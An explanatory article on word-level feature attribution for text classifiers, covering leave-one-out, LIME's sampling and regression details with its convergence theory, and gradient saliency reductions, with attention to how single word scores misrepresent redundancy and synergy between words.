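# Word scores for text classifiers from LIME, gradients and attention, and why they mishandle redundancy and synergy

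## What a word score is, and what redundancy and synergy mean

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, posts by newsgroup, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. A common way to explain a single decision is to give every word of the text a number, then colour the words by score or list the highest-scoring ones. Researchers call this practice feature attribution, and the number an attribution or a word score. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, class it as a local explanation because it concerns the output for one input, whereas a global explanation covers a model's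 behaviour on all or most inputs.

LIME, gradient saliency and attention weights are three widely used sources of word scores. They compute the scores differently, but each gives one number per word, which poorly represents two relations between words. One is redundancy, where several words carry the same evidence, so any one of them would be enough. The other is synergy, where words matter only in combination.

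### From a review to a probability

Suppose a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative is given the review "A superb film with wonderful acting". It first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Common words usually stay whole, while a rare word such as "lackadaisical" may be split into several tokens. The classifier then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the token inside the network.

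The next steps depend on the architecture. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes a small convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. Each filter in the network slides along the sequence of embeddings. At each position, it computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring words, adds a constant, and sets any negative result to zero. The network keeps only each filter's largest value in the text. For each class, a weighted sum of these maxima then gives a raw score, called the logit.

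The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose our review gets a logit of 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative. The probability of positive is then e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95. Larger and newer networks replace the filters with other components, but they still take embeddings as input and produce logits as output.

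### Leave-one-out

A word score is a claim about how one classifier processed one text. A positive score for "superb" in a review means that the word counted towards the class in question, a negative score means that it counted against the class, and a score near zero means that it played little part. The score doesn't describe what the word means in general or whether the classifier got the review right.

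The simplest way to obtain such a number is leave-one-out: delete the word, run the classifier again, and take the difference. If f is the classifier's output for the chosen class,

score(w) = f(text) − f(text without w).

If deleting "superb" lowers the positive logit from 2.0 to 1.4, the word scores 0.6. Scoring all n words of a review takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. The scores depend on whether f is the logit or the probability, and on whether removing a word means deleting it or replacing it with a neutral placeholder.

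Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to three recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. They trained all three on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. A word's score is the relative increase in the negative logarithm of the network's probability for the correct label when the word is removed. (The printed formula has the opposite sign from their tables; the sign here follows the tables.) Averaged over the test sentences containing each word, the score for "wonderful" was 9.5 in their most accurate network and 0.7 in their least accurate, and the score for "masterpiece" was 104 and 3.3.

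Some of that spread comes from the formula. When a network is already confident, the denominator is close to zero, so a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 yields a score of about 9.5. The score cannot drop below −1, however much a word misleads the network. The strongest negative example that Li and colleagues list is "revelatory", at −0.90, in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which is labeled negative. Removing the word helped the network reach the right answer. "Bonehead", in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", scored −0.82 for the same reason. Because Li and colleagues score against the correct label rather than the network's prediction, negative scores help identify the words behind its mistakes.

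### Who reads word scores, and what makes one good

Developers read word scores to find shortcuts, which are accidental regularities in the training data that a classifier relies on. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a well-known example from LIME, in which a classifier had to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It gave one post a 0.58 probability of being about atheism, and the word "Posting" accounted for 0.15 of that. The word has nothing to do with religion, so a classifier that relies on it would fail on text from elsewhere, even though its accuracy on the original collection looked excellent.

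Other readers want to check a decision that affects somebody. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) points to medicine and finance, and to the clauses on automated decisions in the European Union's data protection regulation. Lawyers disagree about the force of those clauses. The practice has continued with newer models. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a paper on how explanations display in right-to-left languages, still describes LIME as popular, despite documented instability from one run to the next.

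For both uses, the scores have to be true of the classifier, and scores that look sensible may not be. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

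They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, yet every highlight would misrepresent how the classifier made its decision. So neither human approval nor improved human performance is evidence of faithfulness. Still, *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared several methods across language tasks and suggests that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible, although it judged plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4.

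Jacovi and Goldberg also note, without endorsing it, the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which faithful word highlighting depends on. Redundancy and synergy are two ways the assumption fails.

### Redundant words and irrelevant words

Suppose that deleting "superb" from our review leaves the output unchanged. The classifier may not use the word at all, or it may use it but produce the same output from "wonderful" when "superb" is missing.

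Research on feature selection, the older problem of choosing which measurements to give a learning algorithm, had already made this distinction. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) uses an example with five yes-or-no features. The label is "yes" when exactly one of X1 and X2 is true. X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant because nobody can predict the label without it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because either can be dropped if the other is kept. X3 and X5 are irrelevant because they contribute nothing in any combination of features. John and colleagues applied four existing definitions of relevance to this example and found fault with all of them. The definition most similar to leave-one-out tests whether a feature adds anything once all the others are known, so it groups X2 and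 X4 with the irrelevant X3 and X5.

Their categories describe features over a whole dataset, but a corresponding distinction applies to one text and one classifier. A word is irrelevant if removing it never changes the classifier's output, whichever other words remain. A word is redundant if other words supply the same evidence, so removing it changes the output little while they are present but matters once they are gone. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give the example of a loan applicant with a low income and high debts. Changing either one alone may not get the loan approved, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that neither had anything to do with the refusal. Redundant words can only be told apart from irrelevant ones by removing several words at once.

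Redundancy can lie in the corpus or in the model, and the two are easily confused. In a collection of news stories, "Los" and "Angeles" nearly always occur together, so the presence of one can be predicted from the other. A classifier trained on those stories may still rely on "Angeles" alone, in which case "Los" has no effect on its output. Conversely, "superb" and "wonderful" may seldom appear in the same review, even though either word is enough for a sentiment classifier to label a review positive.

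Even in the data, words that occur together are not necessarily interchangeable. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an example of two variables that are correlated because both track the class, but whose noise is independent. Averaging them separates the classes better than either does alone, by a factor of √2, because the noise partly cancels. The second variable adds nothing only when the two are perfectly correlated. Since a word score is a claim about a classifier, it has to account correctly for redundancy in the model, and word counts from the corpus cannot show whether it does.

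### Synergy and the interaction term

Synergy is an effect that words have together but that is missing from the sum of their separate effects. Negation is the standard example. Patel and colleagues quote a review that ends "but it is not a bad movie". A classifier rates it positive, but would rate it negative if either "not" or "bad" were missing.

Whether a phrase produces synergy depends on the classifier. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two networks trained on film reviews. DistilBERT, a compact language model already trained on a large body of text, called it positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and they found a positive joint effect between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch called the same sentence negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. Its joint effects were mostly negative,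 between pairs such as "movie" and "bad".

To put a number on the joint effect of two words a and b, start from the change that both make together and subtract the change that each makes alone:

[f(both) − f(neither)] − [f(a only) − f(neither)] − [f(b only) − f(neither)].

This simplifies to the interaction term:

f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither).

"Neither" means that a and b are both absent while the rest of the text stays in place. Patel and colleagues define the term relative to the other words that remain, so the same pair can have a different term in a different context. When no other words remain, the term equals the Harsanyi dividend from cooperative game theory, which measures the surplus that players create by cooperating.

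Information theory has its own concept of synergy. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes it as information about a target that you can get only by looking at several features together. The paper illustrates this with the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, knowing only one of them doesn't help you predict the output, but you can work it out exactly from both. This kind of synergy is a property of a whole distribution of inputs, whereas the interaction term compares four versions of one text.

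### Three two-word classifiers

Three toy classifiers make the possibilities concrete. Let a and b equal 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent.

EITHER is a + b − ab. "Superb" and "wonderful" are an example for the class positive, since one of them is enough and the second adds nothing. BOTH is ab. "Not" and "bad" are an example for the class positive, since the output is 1 only when the two occur together. EXACTLY ONE is a + b − 2ab, the exclusive-or function. "Not" and "bad" are an example for the class negative, since either word alone suggests a complaint but the two together do not.

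| Classifier | Neither | a only | b only | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| BOTH | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| EXACTLY ONE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 |

The operations in the network that Arras and colleagues describe are enough to compute EITHER, BOTH and EXACTLY ONE. Keeping the largest value across the text computes max(a, b), which is EITHER. A filter that sums two neighbouring words, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero computes max(0, a + b − 1), which is BOTH. The final weighted sum can then subtract BOTH from EITHER, which gives EXACTLY ONE.

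A positive term means that the words have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and zero means that the effects add. A negative term can indicate redundancy, as in EITHER, where adding the second word leaves the output unchanged. It can also occur when the second word undoes the effect of the first, as in EXACTLY ONE, which is a joint effect unrelated to shared evidence. All four outputs are needed to distinguish these two cases.

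The sign also depends on the class. If the probabilities of positive and negative sum to 1, then a classifier that computes BOTH for positive computes 1 − ab for negative, and the interaction term turns from +1 into −1. (This is not EXACTLY ONE, which gives the negative class 0 when both words are absent, where 1 − ab gives it 1.)

The interaction term also depends on whether it is computed from the logit or the probability. Suppose a two-class classifier starts from even odds, and each of two words raises the positive logit by 3 whether or not the other is present, while the negative logit stays fixed. The interaction term on the logit is exactly zero, so the words contribute independently. The positive-class probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.95 with one and 0.998 with both. This gives an interaction term of about −0.41, so the words are largely redundant on the probability scale.

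## How LIME scores words

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME removes random groups of words from the text, unlike leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time. It runs the classifier on the words that remain and fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. A word's score is its coefficient in that formula.

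"Model-agnostic" means LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a random forest, a neural network or a model accessible only through someone else's web interface. "Interpretable" refers to the formula's inputs, which are ones for words present and zeros for words absent, even when the classifier uses embeddings. "Local" means the formula has to approximate the classifier only on texts close to the one being explained.

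In general terms, Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g matches the classifier f on altered versions of the text, π weights each version by its closeness to the original, and Ω penalizes the complexity of g. For text, LIME uses a linear g and limits it to K words by setting Ω to infinity for any g that uses more.

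### The algorithm

Ribeiro also published a Python package for LIME, which differs from the paper in a few details. The steps and default settings below follow the package.

The package splits the text at anything that is not a letter, digit or underscore, and lists the d distinct words. An apostrophe counts as a break, so "wasn't" becomes two words, "wasn" and "t". To make each sample, the package draws a number s at random from 1 to d, picks s of the distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. It does this 4,999 times, adds the original text, and runs the classifier on all 5,000 texts. For sample i it keeps the classifier's probability yᵢ for the class in question and a row zᵢ of d entries, one per distinct word, each 1 if the word remains and 0 if it was deleted.

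Samples close to the original count for more. The package measures closeness by the cosine distance between zᵢ and a row of d ones, which depends only on how many words are missing:

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d).

It multiplies D by 100 and converts it into a weight with a kernel of width 25:

π = exp(−(100D)² / (2 × 25²)) = exp(−8D²).

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the kernel without the 2 in the denominator. The 2 comes from a square root that is in the code but not in the paper. A sample that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters gets 0.14.

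The last step is a weighted ridge regression. The package finds the intercept b and the word coefficients wⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²,

with λ = 1. The first sum is the surrogate's squared error, weighted by closeness. The second is the ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero and keeps them from becoming huge when the samples barely determine them. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen words, the penalty makes almost no difference. The package then reports the coefficients in order of absolute size.

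Since yᵢ is a probability, the scores are in units of probability. In a version of the atheism example that comes with the package, the classifier gives a post a 0.57 probability of atheism, and the email header words "Host" and "NNTP" have scores of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that class. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual result is close to that.

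LIME is slower than leave-one-out because it runs the classifier more often. For a text of 35 distinct words, leave-one-out needs 36 runs and LIME needs 5,000. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes.

### A review of six words

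Take "A superb film with wonderful acting" again, and suppose that the classifier pays attention only to "superb" and "wonderful". Its probability of positive is 0.95 with both words, 0.80 with "superb" alone, 0.70 with "wonderful" alone and 0.40 with neither. Here are the original and five of the versions that LIME might generate:

| Words deleted | Text the classifier receives | Weight | Output |
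|---|---|---|---|
| none | A superb film with wonderful acting | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| superb | A film with wonderful acting | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| with, acting | A superb film wonderful | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| A, film, wonderful | superb with acting | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A, superb, with, wonderful | film acting | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| all except wonderful | wonderful | 0.06 | 0.70 |

A six-word text has 2⁶ = 64 versions, so 5,000 samples cover each one many times. The regression gives "superb" a score of 0.30, "wonderful" 0.20, and each of the other four words 0.004, with an intercept of 0.455.

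Leave-one-out would have given "superb" 0.25 and "wonderful" 0.15. "Superb" adds 0.25 when "wonderful" is in the text and 0.40 when it is not. LIME's score of 0.30 is closer to 0.25 because LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original. The classifier ignores "film", and its score of 0.004 is a by-product of fitting an additive formula to a classifier that is not additive. For the review itself, the formula predicts about 0.97, while the classifier's actual output is 0.95. The package returns this prediction along with R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula accounts for, so users can at least see when the fit is bad.

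### How the package chooses words, and what it does with repeats

By default the package reports ten words, which it chooses before the final regression. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing them with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The code keeps the Lasso as an option, but the default method depends on how many words the user requests. According to LIME's documentation, for six words or fewer the package uses forward selection, which repeatedly adds the word that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits a ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01 to all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients. In both cases it then fits the final regression, with a penalty of 1, to the chosen words alone.

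Refitting the formula on only the chosen words can change their scores. Some samples lose many words and others lose few, so across the samples of a longer text, any two words tend to be present together or absent together. When the formula omits a word, part of that word's effect is therefore added to the scores of the words that remain. Suppose each of 30 words adds 0.01 to a classifier's output, whatever else the text contains. If LIME may use all 30 words, it gives each a score of 0.01. If it may use only ten, the sampling and weighting rules above imply a score of about 0.023 for each of the ten. This means scores from explanations of different lengths are not directly comparable, even for the same text and classifier.

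By default, LIME gives all occurrences of a word a single score. If "not" occurs three times in a review, LIME deletes all three at once, so the score describes the effect of having no "not" in the text. A second setting scores each occurrence separately and replaces it with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order "in some way", as nearly every current neural classifier does. The user has to turn it on in LIME, but it is on by default in DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the same package, so the two tools can give different scores for the same review if it repeats words.

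### What the scores converge to

In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) work out what scores LIME would return with unlimited random samples, using the package's own sampling and weighting. They leave out the word-selection step and ignore the ridge penalty, which they consider negligible at 5,000 samples.

Mardaoui and Garreau's main theorem is that, for any classifier with bounded output, the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. Those values depend only on the classifier, the text and the kernel width. The theorem also gives a bound on how many samples are enough, which grows with d⁹ and with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width divided by 100. At the default ν = 0.25, the exponential alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the required number becomes unreasonable for long texts or narrow kernels, so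 only experiments can show whether 5,000 samples bring the coefficients close to their fixed values.

The limiting scores are linear in the classifier, which means the explanation of f + g is the sum of the explanations of f and g. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its LIME scores are the average of the scores for its trees. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed linearity, up to sampling noise, by adding two random forests together. Linearity can fail when LIME selects ten words, because it may choose different words for f, for g and for their sum.

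For a very wide kernel, which weights all samples alike, the limit has a simple approximate form. The score of word j is three times the difference between the classifier's average output over samples that keep word j and the typical value of the same average for the other words. For example, suppose the classifier outputs 1 when "superb" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over samples that keep "superb". Over samples that keep some other given word, the average is 2/3, because those samples tend to have lost fewer words. The score of "superb" is therefore three times 1/3, or 1. A one-word rule like this gives its word a score of exactly 1 and every other word 0 at any kernel width, because an additive formula can reproduce the rule perfectly.

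#### Linear classifiers

A common older kind of text classifier represents a text by one number per dictionary word, its TF-IDF value, and outputs a weighted sum of these numbers. TF stands for term frequency, the number of times mⱼ that the word occurs in the text. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which is high for words that few documents contain:

vⱼ = log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1,

where N is the number of documents in the collection and Nⱼ the number that contain the word. In a collection of 999 documents, a word found in all of them has v = 1 and a word found in nine has v = 5.6. The TF-IDF value of a word is mⱼvⱼ, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all such products in the text, so that every text's vector has length 1.

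For a classifier that multiplies each TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds the results, Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME's score is approximately

1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value.

This is close to the desired result, because LIME returns the word's actual contribution to the sum, its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, multiplied by a constant. The constant exceeds 1 because TF-IDF values are divided by length. When LIME deletes words, the values of the remaining words rise, so a word appears to contribute more in the fragments than in the full text.

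Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for an infinitely wide kernel, then ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a text of 29 distinct words. They were surprised that the formula matched the results well. The value 1.36 comes from 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, where 1.22 and 1.15 approximate the average inflation of a word's value. They are the inflation at the average share of surviving words, (2/3)^(−1/2) and (3/4)^(−1/2), which is less than the average inflation. If no single word dominates the text, the averages are 4/3 and 6/5, and the constant becomes 1.6. The same calculation for a long text at the default width gives about 1.3. The approximation happens to be close to the right value for the default kernel, which would explain the good match.

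#### Products of words

Many rules that depend on several words can be written as weighted sums of products of the indicators zⱼ, which are 1 when word j is present and 0 when it is absent. Examples include the toy classifiers EITHER, BOTH and EXACTLY ONE, and the classifier of the six-word review, which computes 0.40 + 0.40z₁ + 0.30z₂ − 0.15z₁z₂, where z₁ stands for "superb" and z₂ for "wonderful". Because LIME's scores are linear in the classifier, a formula for a single product is enough to score all these classifiers.

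The formula rests on a set of averages that Mardaoui and Garreau call α coefficients. αₚ is the average, over LIME's random deletions, of the sample's weight when p given words all survive, counting zero when any of them is missing. With a wide kernel it is simply the probability that p given words all survive, which is close to 1/(p + 1) in a long text. In general,

αₚ = (1/d) Σₛ P(p given words survive | s deleted) × π(s),

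where s runs from 1 to d and π(s) is the weight of a sample with s words missing. For six words and the default width, α₀ = 0.418, α₁ = 0.273, α₂ = 0.175 and α₃ = 0.108.

For a classifier that outputs the product of p indicators, a word inside the product gets

[(σ₁ + σ₂ + (p − 1)σ₃)αₚ + (d − p)σ₃αₚ₊₁] / c

and a word outside it gets

[(σ₁ + pσ₃)αₚ + (σ₂ + (d − p − 1)σ₃)αₚ₊₁] / c,

with the abbreviations

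- c = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁
- σ₁ = −α₁
- σ₂ = [(d − 2)α₀α₂ − (d − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁] / (α₁ − α₂)
- σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂).

The expressions look forbidding, but the gap between a word inside the product and a word outside it is just

(αₚ − αₚ₊₁) / (α₁ − α₂).

(Mardaoui and Garreau print the factor in this step as σ₂ + σ₃, but their own formula requires σ₂ − σ₃.)

In the six-word review, the product of "superb" and "wonderful" has p = 2, which gives 0.657 for each of the two words and −0.028 for each of the others. The score of "superb" is then 0.40 − 0.15 × 0.657 = 0.30, which matches the regression, and the 0.004 for "film" is −0.15 × −0.028.

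For a very wide kernel the gap simplifies to 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), whatever the length of the text. It is 1 for a single word, 1/2 for two and 3/10 for three. Mardaoui and Garreau give the example of a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". If z₁, z₂ and z₃ indicate the presence of "food", "about" and "everything", the tree computes z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃. In a review that contains all three, "food" scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 above the words the tree ignores, while "about" and "everything" score 1/2 − 3/10 = 0.2 above them. Leave-one-out would give all three words 0, since no single deletion changes the output. LIME scores them above the ignored words because some of its samples lack two or three of them at once. In 100 runs with default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the scores agreed with the theory for the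 default kernel width, and "food", at the root of the tree, scored highest.

These results are reassuring for simple classifiers, but they give no limit on how misleading LIME's scores can be for a large neural network, which is neither linear in TF-IDF nor a short sum of products.

### Why two runs can disagree

The LIME package chooses which words to delete at random, so its scores change from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed. Fixing the seed makes the scores repeatable, but they still depend on the particular deletions drawn with that seed.

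How much the scores change with the seed depends on how far the classifier is from additive. If each word made a fixed contribution regardless of the other words present, any sufficiently varied set of samples would give the same coefficients, apart from the tiny effect of the ridge penalty. When words do interact, the straight-line formula fits badly, and the best-fitting coefficients vary with the samples. In the six-word example, a new seed moves the scores by roughly 0.001. A review with 35 distinct words has about 34 billion versions, so 5,000 samples cover only a tiny fraction of them, and a neural network's output can vary across those versions in far more complicated ways.

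Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight, but later tests found that its explanations can change with the number of samples. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested three neural classifiers, built on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on three collections of texts of different lengths. For each classifier, they explained the same documents with sample sizes between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The explanations were on average 71.5 per cent similar to the default one on IMDB film reviews, and 82 and 84 per cent similar on the other two collections. Similarity was lower for longer documents, and on the film reviews even slight changes in the sample size made a large difference below about 4,000 samples.

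Burger and colleagues take this as evidence that LIME is inherently unstable, but their comparison does not separate the effect of having fewer samples from the effect of having different ones. The 3,000-sample run differs from the default run in both ways, and they do not include the obvious control of two 5,000-sample runs with different seeds. Their figures do show that the default sample size leaves little margin for long texts, and that some earlier work exaggerated the problem by using only 500 samples.

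The same paper then looks for small edits that disrupt the explanation without changing the predicted class. In one example, a classifier predicts peptic ulcers from a patient's description of symptoms, and "joint", from "joint pain", is the third most important word. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moves it to eleventh place. A search algorithm chose those replacements because they disrupted the explanation, so the example shows what a malicious editor could achieve, and ordinary rewording might not have as large an effect.

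The scores depend on kernel width however many samples are drawn, because the width changes the values they converge to. In the six-word example, an infinitely wide kernel raises the scores of "superb" and "wonderful" from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.33 and 0.23. As the kernel narrows, versions missing two or more words lose their influence, and without the ridge penalty the scores would approach the leave-one-out values of 0.25 and 0.15. A score from a narrow kernel therefore measures a word's effect when nearly all the other words are present, while one from a wide kernel measures its average effect across fragments of all sizes.

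These two quantities can have opposite signs. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one document against the kernel width. The score was negative around ν = 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which is close to the default of 0.25. A sample that has lost half its words has a weight of 0.50 at the default width and 0.01 at ν = 0.1, so LIME fits the formula to quite different texts at the two widths. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in several respects.

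By default, Interpreto, another library for explaining language models, computes LIME scores from 100 altered texts instead of 5,000, alters each word with a fixed probability of 0.5, and explains logits. The α coefficients above depend on how the LIME package draws the number of deletions, so Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas do not apply to Interpreto. Anyone who reports LIME scores needs to name the implementation, sample size and kernel width.

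### Texts that nobody would write

Most of the samples LIME gives a review classifier are fragments such as "superb with acting" and "film acting", which are unlike the reviews it was trained on. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of distinct words, from one to all of them, so about half the samples lose more than half of their distinct words. The kernel gives these samples less weight, but in a long text at the default width they still carry about 18 per cent of the total, and the weighted average sample lacks about 30 per cent of its words. Leave-one-out has the same problem in a milder form, since it removes only one word at a time.

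Classifiers aren't usually trained to handle fragments of text, but their predictions on fragments affect LIME's scores. Suppose that a sentiment classifier leans towards negative when a text is short and broken, so that the probability of positive falls steadily, by 0.3 in total, as LIME removes all the words from a 30-word review. The predictions are the same as if each word added 0.01. LIME will therefore credit every word with 0.01, or ten words with 0.023 each if it is limited to ten, although no word in particular is responsible. With that limit, a user would see ten words that seem to support the positive verdict, and nothing in the display would show that the effect came from the length of the text.

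Replacing words instead of deleting them preserves the text's length and word positions, but the choice of replacement matters. "UNKWORDZ" does not appear in any classifier's training data, and a neural network will probably split it into several meaningless pieces. The ferret library, which compares explanation methods, masks words by default when it runs LIME. Models such as BERT are first trained to fill in masked words, but their later training as classifiers usually includes no masks, so a text full of masks is still unlike the texts they learned to classify.

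Somebody who asks why the classifier called this review positive wants to know how it handles reviews. A score that depends heavily on the classifier's outputs for fragments such as "film acting" doesn't measure that. Those outputs are still facts about the classifier, which is a function defined on every possible string, and LIME describes that function correctly as far as the linear fit allows.

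A good fit does not guarantee a reliable explanation. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, calls the generation of artificial texts "the main issue". It warns that a surrogate can fit these texts well merely because they are too easy and uniform, or because the kernel is so narrow that few of them receive much weight. R² measures how well the surrogate agrees with the classifier on the generated texts, not whether those texts resemble the classifier's real inputs.

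Evidence that does not rely on fragments of the text is more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues also counted how often "Posting", the shortcut in the atheism example, appeared in the training data. It occurred in 22 per cent of the posts, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group.

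## How gradient saliency scores words

Gradient saliency measures how the class logit would change if the numbers in a word's embedding changed slightly. A neural network's structure makes this easy to calculate. The method needs only the original text, whereas LIME runs the classifier on thousands of fragments. Unlike LIME, however, gradient saliency needs access to the inside of the network.

### The gradient of a logit

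Let z be the positive logit for a review, and let e₁ to e_d be the d numbers in the embedding of "superb". The derivative ∂z/∂eₖ is the rate at which the logit rises as the kth number increases and everything else stays fixed. The d derivatives together form a vector called the gradient:

g = (∂z/∂e₁, …, ∂z/∂e_d).

If the embedding moves by a small vector δ, the logit changes by approximately

g · δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

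Backpropagation computes g. After the usual forward pass on the review, it applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the logit back to the embeddings. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. One backward pass gives the gradient for every word. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for one example on a large language model of 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. LIME would need 5,000 forward passes.

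Each occurrence of a word has its own gradient and therefore its own score, unlike in LIME's default setting.

### From a vector to one number

An embedding of 300 numbers has a gradient of 300 numbers, and a reader wants one score per word. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare four ways of reducing the vector:

| Reduction | Formula | Can be negative? |
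|---|---|---|
| Mean | (g₁ + … + g_d) / d | yes |
| L1 norm | \|g₁\| + … + \|g_d\| | no |
| L2 norm | √(g₁² + … + g_d²) | no |
| Gradient × input | e₁g₁ + … + e_dg_d | yes |

The L2 norm is the length of the gradient. Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the word's own embedding.

The choice can change which word comes first. Suppose a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings reads "Wonderful music, superb acting, dull plot", and three of the words have these embeddings and gradients for the positive logit:

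| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Mean | L1 | L2 | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| wonderful | (0.2, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| dull | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.00 | 1.60 | 1.13 | −0.40 |

"Superb" scores higher than "wonderful" with the L1 norm but lower with the L2 norm. "Dull" scores highest with both norms, scores zero with the mean, and has a negative score only with gradient × input.

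The mean has a sign, but the sign is close to meaningless. If we flip the sign of the second number in every embedding and of the weights applied to it, the classifier gives the same output for every text. But the gradient of "superb" becomes (0.6, −0.6) and that of "dull" becomes (0.8, 0.8), so the mean for "superb" falls from 0.60 to 0.00 and the mean for "dull" rises from 0.00 to 0.80. The other three reductions do not change. When Lopardo and colleagues scored one review with seven methods, all seven gave high weight to "questionable", but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as counting against the positive class. The mean was among the five that did not.

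Replacing a word's embedding e with the zero vector changes it by −e, so the linear approximation predicts that the logit will fall by g · e. This is the gradient × input score. It therefore estimates the leave-one-out score, in logits, with the zero vector as the placeholder.

The estimate is exact when the logit is a linear function of the average embedding of the n words, z = w · (average of e) + b. The gradient for every word is then w/n, so the gradient's mean, L1 norm and L2 norm each give "superb" and "with" identical scores. Gradient × input gives each word w · e/n, which is what the word adds to the logit. The norms measure how sensitive the classifier is to a change at a given position, and in this classifier that sensitivity is the same at every position.

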